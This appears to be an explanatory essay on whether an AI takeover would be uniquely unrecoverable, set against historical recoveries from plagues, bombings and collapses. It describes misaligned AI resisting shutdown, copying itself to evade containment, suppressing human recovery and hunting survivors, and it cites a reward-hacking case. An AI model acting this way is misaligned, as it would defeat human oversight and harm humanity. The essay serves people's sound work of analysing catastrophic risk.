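# Is AI takeover uniquely unrecoverable? The argument from an adversary that stays in place

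## What does it mean to call an AI takeover unrecoverable?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would gain control of the world's decisive resources and institutions against the will of humans. This has never happened, and researchers disagree widely about whether it ever will. Many of those who worry about it also claim that its aftermath would differ from that of a plague or a nuclear war. Those disasters do their damage and stop, and the survivors can start to rebuild. An AI that had taken control would still be in place, able to notice attempts at recovery and defeat them. If that is right, a takeover could be unrecoverable even if it killed fewer people than the Black Death.

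In writing about catastrophe, "recovery" can mean the return of the human population, of industry or of political freedom, and these need not return together.

### Misaligned AI and the pursuit of power

The worry concerns AI agents. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference, defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with what its makers and the people it affects want. Misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) traces it to the difficulty of specifying objectives and to training that instils goals the developers did not choose. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika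 and Woodside, 2023) describes a harmless case from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets over and over. It outscored an ordinary racer even though it crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race.

An AI takeover requires great capability as well as a badly chosen goal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the risk as advanced AI that is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The paper lists takeover by the humans who control such systems as a separate risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is more exact about the ability required. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research,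 military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using a model of the world that is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if they resisted being switched off.

The usual explanation for why such a system would seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith defines power as, roughly, whatever is useful to many different agents with many different aims, so an agent may seek it without valuing it for its own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot do this if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. There is a little experimental evidence for the general mechanism. When OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a space full of movable objects, the hiders learned to build shelters although they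 were rewarded only for staying hidden. The agents acquired useful means that nobody had rewarded directly, but this happened inside a game and does not show an AI seeking power over people. Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe both examples, expect the tendency to be weaker in systems with simple, easily achieved goals. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called highly unstable, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

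### How many die, and what comes back

Discussions of risk often rank disasters on a single scale. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population over a wide area but allows eventual recovery. Their examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. They give a higher rank to existential risks, from which humanity could never recover its full potential. This ranking combines severity (here, how many people die) with recoverability (whether what was lost can return). A continent can lose a third of its people without permanent damage to its prospects, and a disaster that kills nobody could still be permanent.

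Recovery can mean three things. *Population recovery* means that human numbers return to roughly their earlier level. *Technological recovery* means that survivors or their descendants regain industrial technology. *Recovery of self-rule* means that humans regain the power to decide their own future.

Recovery from a catastrophe can mean regaining population, industry or self-rule, and a society can have one without the others. Suppose an epidemic kills half the two million people of an island republic, the government falls, and a neighbouring power lands troops who restore order and never leave. The islanders farm with oxen for forty years, and their numbers return to two million before anyone restarts a power station. After eighty years the steelworks and universities run as well as they ever did, but a foreign governor still makes every important decision, and his police break up any party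 that calls for independence. Five thousand descendants of families who fled the landing live in the mountains, governed only by their own council and without electricity.

Calling an AI takeover unrecoverable mainly means, or should mean, that humans could never regain self-rule. An AI in control of the world might leave billions of people alive, and even comfortable, and the takeover would still be complete. This limits how much we can conclude from the history of population growth after plagues, and it also limits a popular objection. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) because some people live in places so remote that killing them all would be incredibly difficult. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article from the educational site AISafety.info,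 replies that an expanding AI industry could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, since it would not be confined to a blast radius like a bomb or meet antibodies like a germ. The article concedes that people might live on if the AI cared about them even slightly. But even if the forecasters are right and small groups survive in the Arctic, the difficulty of killing them doesn't show whether they or their descendants could ever govern the world again.

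### When a loss counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and defined it as a risk whose adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", a definition reproduced in LessWrong's *Existential risk* entry. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Carlsmith adopts this definition. Both definitions include outcomes other than extinction.

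In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a set of rulers or goals, becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. Extinction leaves a world without humans. *Unrecoverable collapse* leaves humans without civilisation. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord imagines a catastrophe that brings down civilisation and ruins the environment. *Unrecoverable dystopia* leaves civilisation intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value.

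An AI takeover could end in extinction, dystopia or unrecoverable collapse. If the AI killed everyone, whether it stayed in place would hardly matter to the victims, since nobody would be left to attempt a recovery. If humans lived on under its control, the outcome would be closest to dystopia, and this is where the claim that the AI stays and resists matters most. Unrecoverable collapse is a weaker comparison than it may seem, because Grey and Segerie cite an argument that a collapse from which no later civilisation ever rebuilds is extremely unlikely.

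Permanent loss of self-rule and existential catastrophe are not quite the same thing. The fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that even a takeover that ended in human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with very good lives. AISafety.info's introductory article *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* argues that this outcome is improbable because joy and consciousness are unlikely to be useful to a misaligned AI's projects. That argument concerns what the AI would value, not how long its rule would last.

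The word "permanently" causes trouble of its own, because nobody could observe permanence at the time. Greaves asks what an observer should say shortly after a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks very likely to last. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, the observer cannot be sure that one has occurred, since the regime might yet turn out to be short-lived. Greaves therefore prefers definitions in terms of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In its simplest version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

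E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

Here V is the value of the future and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The factor α sets how large a fraction of the future must be at stake. Greaves suggests that 90% would do, and that 50% would also be reasonable.

A simple case shows how this affects the meaning of "unrecoverable". Suppose the future has an expected value of 100 before a takeover, and extinction has a value of 0. After the takeover, humanity has a probability r of recovering everything, and a future without recovery is worth the same as extinction. The takeover then reduces the expected value by 100 × (1 − r). With α at 90%, it counts as an existential catastrophe if r is below 10%, and with α at 50%, if r is below 50%. A takeover can therefore qualify while a real chance of recovery remains, so it is more useful to ask how likely recovery is. One natural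 way to analyze this is to use the yearly chance of recovery, which is the probability that recovery begins in a given year if it has not begun before.

People living under such a regime might badly misjudge that probability. In Greaves's case *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance movement forms, whose members reasonably expect to win within their lifetimes. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that powerful AI technology has made the regime impossible to overthrow. Most people would say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, and that later discovery of the lock-in would merely reveal it. The simple formula wrongly counts the discovery itself as a catastrophe, because learning of the lock-in would sharply lower expected value. Greaves fixes this by considering only what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence for.

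### From containing a harm to recovering from one

The case for treating AI takeover as special depends on the difference between two sources of harm. A *passive hazard*, such as radioactive fallout, has no aims and does not respond to what people do about it. A *persistent adversary* is an agent that stays in place after a catastrophe and tries to prevent recovery.

The broader worry about existential catastrophe from AI is older than this contrast. Carlsmith cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Bostrom in 2014 among those who had expressed it. In the preface to his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom already warned that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, which is close to the claim about recovery.

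Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking AI systems with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage "remains passive", and later writers repeat the comparison. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it is not "trying" to spread, whereas power-seeking AI systems would be trying, in sophisticated ways, to undermine human efforts to stop them. He grants in a footnote that pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo" (hypothetical microscopic machines that replicate without limit) are a closer analogy than fallout. These are *self-copying agents*, meaning organisms, machines or programs that copy themselves and may adapt by selection, with or without foresight. Carlsmith answers that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence.

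In this passage, Carlsmith is explaining why people might fail to stop a problem in time. An AI that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore sees much less reason to think that people would fail to "notice, contain, and correct" such a problem before it became an existential one. That reassurance does not apply to an AI that seeks power. He does say that humans could end up permanently disempowered, but his comparison with contamination supports a claim about containment and provides little evidence about what people could do fifty years after containment had failed.

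Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument, adding oil spills to the comparison. They call power-seeking AIs with goals separate from ours "uniquely adversarial", meaning that such AIs would resist attempts to contain them, for example by making backup copies in case people deactivated some. They acknowledge drawing heavily on Carlsmith's work, so their agreement with him is not independent support. They are more guarded about the aftermath, saying only that loss of control over self-preserving systems "could be hard to recover from". They also describe how people could lose control without a struggle. People hand over more and more to AI systems, the systems start to behave in unintended ways years or decades later, and by then people may be unable to take back the automated operations.

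AISafety.info's article makes the claim about recovery explicitly. It argues that pandemics, environmental disasters and even nuclear wars would probably leave part of civilisation alive to rebuild, whereas a takeover would bring an adversary that keeps reshaping the world for its own ends rather than striking a "one-off blow". The article treats permanence as "an inherent feature" of an AI taking control for its own long-term purposes.

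That last step needs more argument. An AI with long-term purposes would have a reason to keep power, but many rulers have had strong reasons to keep power and lost it anyway. A misaligned AI also need not have long-term purposes, and Carlsmith's account of planning agents explicitly does not assume them.

On the imaginary island, the republic failed to stop the troops from landing. The islanders can infer little from that failure about their chances in a revolt sixty years later, when the occupying power may be poorer, at war elsewhere, or tired of the expense. Similarly, an AI that outwitted its overseers during one critical month would have defeated containment, but to prevent recovery it would have to keep succeeding, even against people not yet born, for as long as anyone wanted control back. Its first victory might make later ones easier, because people who have lost their weapons, factories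 and communications are weaker opponents than people who still have them.

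## What would have to be true for recovery never to come?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts this definition and bases a classification on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". People might still achieve an extremely costly recovery, but if recovery is impossible, every attempt anyone ever makes will fail, and that claim requires several premises.

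### The argument in premises

1. The AI remains after the catastrophe.
2. It has a reason to oppose human recovery.
3. It can detect attempts at recovery and defeat them.
4. No outside power can intervene on the side of the humans.
5. Its advantage over the humans does not decay.

The conclusion is that humans never regain self-rule.

To stay in power, the AI has to keep working. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation research institute, led a small team that tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone. He reports in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that such an AI would have to be able to operate without human support. An AI that wrecked the electricity supply while seizing power might not be able to keep running.

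An AI that had taken over might oppose recovery because people who had rebuilt their industry could build a second powerful AI to compete with it. AISafety.info gives this as a motive for killing humans deliberately. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also think, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that AIs might wipe out humanity to prevent it from making competitors. The motive is strongest while people can still build a rival AI. AISafety.info allows that humanity might later pose no threat, but adds that by then people would be extremely easy to kill.

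Humans could also lose control with nothing opposing them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that AI could disrupt that ability without gaining control itself. Gruetzemacher calls cases with systemic causes accidental loss of control. One of his examples is a group of AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise. Breaking the links between the systems ends the problem, whereas an adversary adapts to whatever people try. Accidental loss of control could be very hard to repair, but the argument from a persistent adversary does not apply to it.

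Detecting and defeating every attempt at recovery is the most demanding requirement. According to Chin and colleagues, anyone in control needs to sense what is happening, decide what to do, and intervene, with enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. They are mainly interested in how humans can keep control, but their definition covers any actor, so a ruling AI would need these abilities too. It could miss a workshop in a valley where it had no sensors, or notice a revolt and respond too late. Greater intelligence would help, though how much is unclear. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who describes an AI outmanoeuvring human resistance must explain why it would have the abilities to do so.

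A complete takeover would leave no human state free to help, so outside help would most likely have to come from another AI. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single AI to dominate the world, since many systems seeking power could together cause the same loss for humans. If several AIs shared control, one of them might find human allies useful against the others, but the AIs might equally well agree to keep humans out of power.

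### Plagues, bombs and tyrants

A germ may linger for centuries, but it has no goals, so it cannot deliberately obstruct recovery or target hospitals. Any advantage it has also tends to shrink as survivors become immune. Unless the plague has reached everywhere, people from unaffected regions can help.

A nuclear bomb fails the test more completely, because the explosion is over almost at once. The fallout remains, but it is a passive hazard, and its radioactivity declines regardless of what people do. People outside the affected area could also send help, except after a worldwide war.

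A tyrant is much closer to the AI in the argument. He remains after seizing power, he has every reason to prevent a revolt, and his police can often detect and defeat one. The foreign governor of the imaginary island meets all three conditions. However, a rival state might arm the families in the mountains. Even without such interference, a human ruler grows old, and his heirs may quarrel.

A global dictatorship would have no rival states to fear. If it also had technology that made revolt hopeless, as in Greaves's case of a secret lock-in, it might satisfy every premise. The difference between an AI and a tyrant therefore depends mostly on whether outsiders can intervene and on how long each can keep its advantage.

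### Nobody left, or nobody free

Recovery could fail to come because nobody survives or because the survivors are held down. These two routes need different premises.

Extinction needs no adversary once it has happened. The AI could break down the next morning and the human loss would be just as permanent, as it would be after an asteroid that killed everyone. (Whether intelligent life might evolve again is a separate question.)

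An adversary might matter a great deal just before extinction, though. Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat, which is close to the tournament forecasters' objection. They concluded that even using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would spare over 800,000, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team still thought extinction was possible, judging that a combination of pathogens might approach total lethality and that industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the planet too hot to live on. But isolated communities would try to hide from a pandemic, and Vermeer writes in Scientific American that follow-up actions would be needed to complete the extinction after society began to collapse.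 Unlike a germ or a bomb, an AI that remained could take those actions.

If people survive under the AI's control, by contrast, the premises have to go on holding year after year.

### How quickly must the chances fall?

Some simple arithmetic shows what this demands. The numbers are purely an illustration, since nobody knows the chance of overthrowing an AI. Let r(t) be the yearly chance of recovery t years after the takeover, counting only recoveries that go on to succeed. (In the earlier example about expected value, r stood for the overall probability of recovery.) If the yearly chance is always 2%, there is a 98% chance of no recovery in the first year, 98% of 98% for the first two years, and so on. For a chance that changes smoothly, the same reasoning gives

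P(no recovery by year T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt)

The integral adds up the yearly chances, and the exponential turns the total into a probability. The probability that recovery never comes is the value this approaches as T increases without limit.

If the chance of recovery is a constant 2% a year, the yearly chances add up to 4 after 200 years, so the chance of no recovery by then is exp(−4), or about 2%. The total keeps growing without limit, so the chance that recovery never comes is zero. The AI in this example stays in place, never loses interest and never weakens, but it still has about a 98% chance of losing control within two centuries.

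Suppose the yearly chance of recovery starts at a and shrinks continuously at a rate b, so that r(t) = a × exp(−bt). The total can never exceed a/b, and the chance that recovery never comes is exp(−a/b). If the yearly chance starts at 2%, the chance that recovery never comes is exp(−0.2), about 82%, when b is 10% a year, and exp(−2), about 14%, when b is 1% a year.

For comparison, the table also includes a passive hazard that loses half its strength every 30 years. Recovery is impossible at first, but the yearly chance of recovery rises towards 2% as the hazard fades.

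| Yearly chance of recovery | No recovery after 50 years | No recovery after 200 years | No recovery ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2% | 37% | 2% | 0% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks at 1% a year | 46% | 18% | 14% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks at 10% a year | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Starts at 0%, rises towards 2% as a hazard fades | 67% | 4% | 0% |

After fifty years, the people living with the fading hazard have a 67% chance of not having recovered, compared with 46% for the people whose adversary is slowly gaining on them. In the long run, though, the people facing the fading hazard have far better prospects, because recovery gets easier as the hazard fades.

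The formula with a shrinking rate is standard. Medical statisticians call it the defective Gompertz distribution and use it for illnesses in which some patients never relapse. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) credits it to Cantor and Shuster in 1992 and gives the same expression, in different notation, for the share of patients who are cured. *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) writes the formula slightly differently and reaches the same limit. In medicine the event is relapse, but here it is recovery from a takeover, so the "cured" share corresponds to the worlds that never recover. The 2020 paper also warns that the rate in this model can only go down, which is an important limitation. A real ruler would have bad years in which the rate rose, and a single very bad one could add more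 to the total than a century of quiet decline.

The yearly chance of a successful revolt might fall because the AI keeps getting stronger. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* imagines an AI whose industry grows exponentially, with much shorter doubling times than people are used to. Suppose, crudely, that human strength stays constant and that the chance of a successful revolt halves whenever the AI's industry doubles. If the industry doubles every seven years, the chance shrinks by about 10% a year. If it doubles every seventy years, the chance shrinks by about 1% a year. People might also forget skills that they had no opportunity to use. We would need separate evidence to tell whether an AI's advantage would grow or decay.

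On the simplified assumptions used earlier, a takeover meets Greaves's stricter standard for an existential catastrophe if the chance of no recovery exceeds 90%, and the looser standard if it exceeds 50%. In the same model, a yearly chance of recovery that starts at 2% would have to shrink by about 19% a year to meet the stricter standard and by about 3% a year to meet the looser one. If the AI were stronger at the outset, the decline could be slower. For example, if the yearly chance started at 0.1%, shrinking by 1% a year would be enough for a 90% chance of no recovery.

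Recovery is still certain in the end if the yearly chance of it falls towards zero too slowly. If the chance after t years is 1/(t + 50), it starts at 2% and falls to 1% after 50 years and 0.2% after 450, but the sum of the yearly chances still grows without limit. The chance that recovery has not yet come is 20% after 200 years and 1% after 4,950, and it continues to fall towards zero.

So premise 5 is too weak, because an advantage that merely does not decay keeps the yearly chance of recovery steady, and a steady chance above zero eventually brings recovery. For the conclusion to follow, either the AI must be unable to fail, so that the yearly chance is exactly zero, or its advantage must keep growing fast enough, and staying in place does not by itself achieve either.

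Growth has limits, and *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* mentions the finite matter and energy of the solar system. If the yearly chance of recovery shrank at 10% a year for a century and then stopped shrinking, it would settle at a little under one in a million. Recovery would then be certain eventually, but the average wait would be roughly a million years, which would be little comfort to anyone living under the AI. Chin and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Stix and colleagues to grade loss of control by its persistence as well as its severity. That kind of scale is more useful than a yes or no in a case like this, where recovery is certain but probably very distant.

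The model also supports the earlier point that nobody could observe permanence at the time. The chance of no recovery after 200 years is 20% if the yearly chance of recovery is 1/(t + 50), and 18% if it starts at 2% and shrinks by 1% a year. After two centuries without recovery, observers could barely tell a world that was certain to recover eventually from one that started with a 14% chance of never recovering. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who claims a loss is irreversible to explain why the routes to recovery would stay closed.

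### The only risk, the likeliest, or one of several

People who call AI takeover unrecoverable may be making stronger or weaker claims. The strongest is that AI is the *only* unrecoverable risk. This is false, because anything that killed everyone would also be unrecoverable, and Vermeer himself says that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. A defender could restrict the claim to catastrophes that leave survivors, but would still have to rule out a permanently ruined environment and a worldwide human dictatorship.

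The weakest claim is that AI takeover may be one of several risks from which humanity might never recover, and it is much easier to defend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a stable global totalitarian regime as a grand challenge in its own right, even if a successful revolution were possible but very unlikely. The paper argues that humanity would keep its potential in such a world but would have lost most of its expected value.

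The more interesting claim is that AI takeover is the *most likely* to be unrecoverable. Scher and colleagues come close to saying this. They think humanity could probably survive the other large risks from AI, including wars, biological weapons and police states, and they see a "greater and more irreversible risk" in AIs that stop being passive tools. But they judge the other risks by whether humanity would survive them, and people could survive under a police state without ever getting rid of it.

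This comparative claim is about the probability that recovery never comes, given that the catastrophe has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from the probability of the catastrophe itself. Multiplying the two gives the risk of permanent loss from that catastrophe. (They count a gradual loss of human influence without a catastrophe separately.) Suppose that a takeover has a 2% chance of happening and an 80% chance of being permanent if it does, while a terrible pandemic has a 40% chance of happening and a 1% chance of being permanent. The takeover then carries a 1.6% risk of permanent loss and the pandemic 0.4%, although the pandemic is twenty times as likely. If the chance of a takeover were only 0.2%, the pandemic would carry the greater risk of permanent loss. The argument from a persistent adversary supports a high chance that a takeover would be permanent, but has no bearing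 on how likely a takeover is.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the probability of a takeover being permanent, given that one happens, can rise even as the world becomes safer. Imagine ten equally likely ways for an AI takeover to happen, six of them recoverable and four permanent. Better safeguards block five of the recoverable ones and one of the permanent ones. The permanent share of the remaining ways rises from 40% to 75%, even though the risk of permanent loss falls by a quarter.

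## How have people recovered from plagues, wars and collapses?

If a hazard fades and nothing opposes the survivors, recovery should become easier with time, and history is mostly consistent with this. After plagues, bombings and the fall of states, populations have usually grown back over decades or centuries. Most lost technology has also returned, though some places and skills were lost permanently.

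### The Black Death and Hiroshima

In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and about a tenth of the world's people. These figures come from a video script by A Happier World, which summarises a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Europe's population took about two centuries to return to its earlier level. This was a slow recovery, since even if half the population had died, it would have needed to grow by only 0.35% a year to recover in that time.

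Institutions and technology survived much better. England still had a working Parliament, which in 1351 passed the Statute of Labourers to try to hold wages at their pre-plague level. According to the script, the plague did little harm to Europe's technological and economic development. Some scholars argue that it even helped. The survivors had up to twice as many resources each, workers were scarce, and high wages gave employers a reason to invest in machines, which on this view contributed to the British Industrial Revolution. Luisa Rodriguez describes this argument and the evidence against it in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation* (2022). The economic historian Gregory Clark found that the gains were gone within a century. Frey objects that other European countries also had the plague but did not industrialise when Britain did. The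 evidence supports only the claim that losing a third of its people did not stop Europe from developing.

Hiroshima recovered much faster. The atomic bomb of 1945 killed about 140,000 people and at least partly destroyed 90% of the city's buildings. Within days a bank had reopened, a few trains were running and the water pumps were working again. The population returned to its earlier level within a decade, and the city now has 1.2 million people. But the rest of Japan could supply food, materials and new residents. The Allied forces that occupied the country until 1952 also had no interest in keeping Hiroshima in ruins, and an occupier that did could have slowed or prevented the recovery.

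### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Famous disasters make a poor sample, because we remember them for being unusual. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 regions on six continents over 30,000 years. Most of the people in these regions left no written records, so the researchers relied on radiocarbon dates. Larger populations leave more datable material, so the number of dated finds from a period is a rough index of its population.

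The team fitted a curve of expected growth for each region and counted a downturn wherever the index fell significantly below it. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. About 30% lasted 50 years or less, and 29 (about 19%) lasted more than 500 years.

They then measured how far each population fell and how much of the loss it regained. Let b be the index at the start of a downturn, x its lowest value and e its value at the end.

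Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose the index starts at 100, falls to 60 and climbs back to 90 by the end of the downturn. Resistance is then 0.43, where 1 would mean no decline at all. Resilience is 0.6, where 1 would mean a full return and 0 no return. The median resilience across all the downturns was 0.64, equivalent to regaining about 78% of what was lost. In 86% of cases the population was still below its starting level when the downturn ended, and another downturn often began before it had fully recovered.

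Populations that had suffered downturns more frequently tended to lose less in the next one (resistance) and to regain more afterwards (resilience). Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learn about their landscape from a downturn and come out of it with stronger networks for sharing what they know. Florian Jehn concludes in *How long until recovery after collapse* that modern civilisation might recover more slowly because it has had little practice at recovering from collapse.

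The study calculates each downturn's frequency by dividing its place in the region's sequence by its own length. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. This makes short downturns count as frequent almost by definition, and if they also tend to be shallow, part of the association may come from the arithmetic. The history of the Pueblo societies of the south-western United States also gives reason for caution, because living through earlier upheavals evidently did not make them safe from later ones. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examined eight centuries of annual data on building and climate, covering five social transformations, and found that a loss of resilience systematically preceded collapse.

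The sample also leaves out studies that reported no downturns, so we cannot use it to estimate how often people avoided decline altogether. *Bucking the trend* (Plunkett and Swindles, 2022) describes one case where they did, a remote upland in the north of Ireland that people kept occupying through all the climate swings of the last thousand years.

### Places and skills that never came back

The Norse farming society in Greenland never recovered. Riris and colleagues mention that the settlers shifted to a narrow diet of seafood, which protected them from crop failures in the short run but left them more vulnerable as the North Atlantic cooled. Their settlements had disappeared by about 1500, though the Inuit lived on in Greenland.

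Between 1200 and 1150 BC the Hittite empire and the palace states of Mycenaean Greece fell, for reasons that historians still dispute. The Greeks lost their script, Linear B, and when they began to write again centuries later they used an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians. Nobody could read Linear B again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952. The city of Rome, which had once held a million people, shrank sharply in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. By then many other cities had long been larger.

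Skills can disappear even when examples of the finished product survive. Builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing. People in the Torres Islands of Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Rodriguez discusses both cases and gives a general reason why small populations lose skills. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group may have no exceptional pupil to make up the difference. She thinks books would protect a modern society from much of this, although they are a poor way to pass on the practical side of medicine or science.

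These losses were real but local. Other people still lived in Greenland, and the Greeks learned to write again from their neighbours.

### Could 800,000 people repopulate the world?

In a separate essay, Rodriguez works through three hypothetical global catastrophes to ask whether the collapse of civilisation would soon lead to human extinction. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial food, water and power, failing together for more than six months.

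| Immediate deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance that collapse leads directly to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died and everything else stayed intact. If it did collapse, the goods left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for at most about a year, and she expects a violent struggle over them. Perhaps 10 to 100 million people would survive, and the remaining supplies might last them between one year and ten or more. They could use this "grace period", a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

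Survivors of a collapse might not learn the skills they need in time. More than a hundred men of the Franklin Expedition died slowly in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted successfully for millennia, because they lacked the Inuit's knowledge. Rodriguez answers that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers who already know how to feed themselves. She also checked a popular survival handbook for the information that would have saved several lost expeditions, and found almost all of it.

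In the case where 90% of people die, a nuclear war also causes a nuclear winter. In the climate models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30 °C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5 to 10 °C in the Southern, so farming could continue in places such as New Zealand and Australia. The cooling would last ten years at most. She expects mass starvation, with between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people surviving.

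In the case where 99.99% of people die, about as many survive as with the pathogen that Vermeer's team considered. Food might be less of a problem than in the milder cases, because so few people would be left to eat it. Rodriguez calculates that even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so most of them would spoil before anyone could use them. She still expects the supplies to keep people alive for well over a decade.

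Group size is a more serious concern. The *minimum viable population* is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. If the survivors were scattered in 80,000 bands of ten, every band would be too small. But if the bands were spread evenly over the land, each would only have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. People would gather along rivers and roads and in abandoned cities. They could also travel by car, since some cars would run for the first few years, and signal with fires or repaired radios.

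This calculation ignores oceans and mountains, and it assumes that the survivors want to meet, when they might hide from one another for fear of infection or attack. But hiding would cause extinction only if thousands of separate groups avoided each other for a whole generation. Even a group below the minimum size could still survive. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, and although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases, their numbers grew rapidly. Rodriguez spent about an hour on group size and describes the whole analysis as a first step, so her figures are best read as a check on whether extinction is plausible.

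She also gives some simple odds. If there are n groups, each with a probability p of dying out, and what happens to one has no effect on the others, then

P(extinction) = pⁿ

Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is 45%. At 90%, the highest figure Rodriguez finds believable, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 5,000. She expects droughts, storms and disease to cut the population to tens of thousands but not to wipe it out. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors.

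Rodriguez acknowledges that her reassuring results depend heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as when a drought in Patagonia does not kill farmers in Tasmania. But if a single cause has even a 5% chance of killing everyone in every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. An agent that went looking for survivors would be such a cause. Her odds are for disasters that leave no such agent behind, so we cannot simply apply them to a hostile AI.

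### How long would it take to rebuild industry?

Humanity could survive for millennia without regaining industrial technology. In her companion analysis of stagnation, Rodriguez considers a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants return to hunting and gathering. She wrote the analysis in 2019 and 2020 and later published it, warning that parts are probably "substantially wrong".

She thinks that farming would return within years if the climate allowed it. People invented agriculture independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so it can hardly have depended on rare luck. The Industrial Revolution is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians believe that Rome or Song China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, came close to an industrial revolution. Others think that Britain had an unusual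 combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention.

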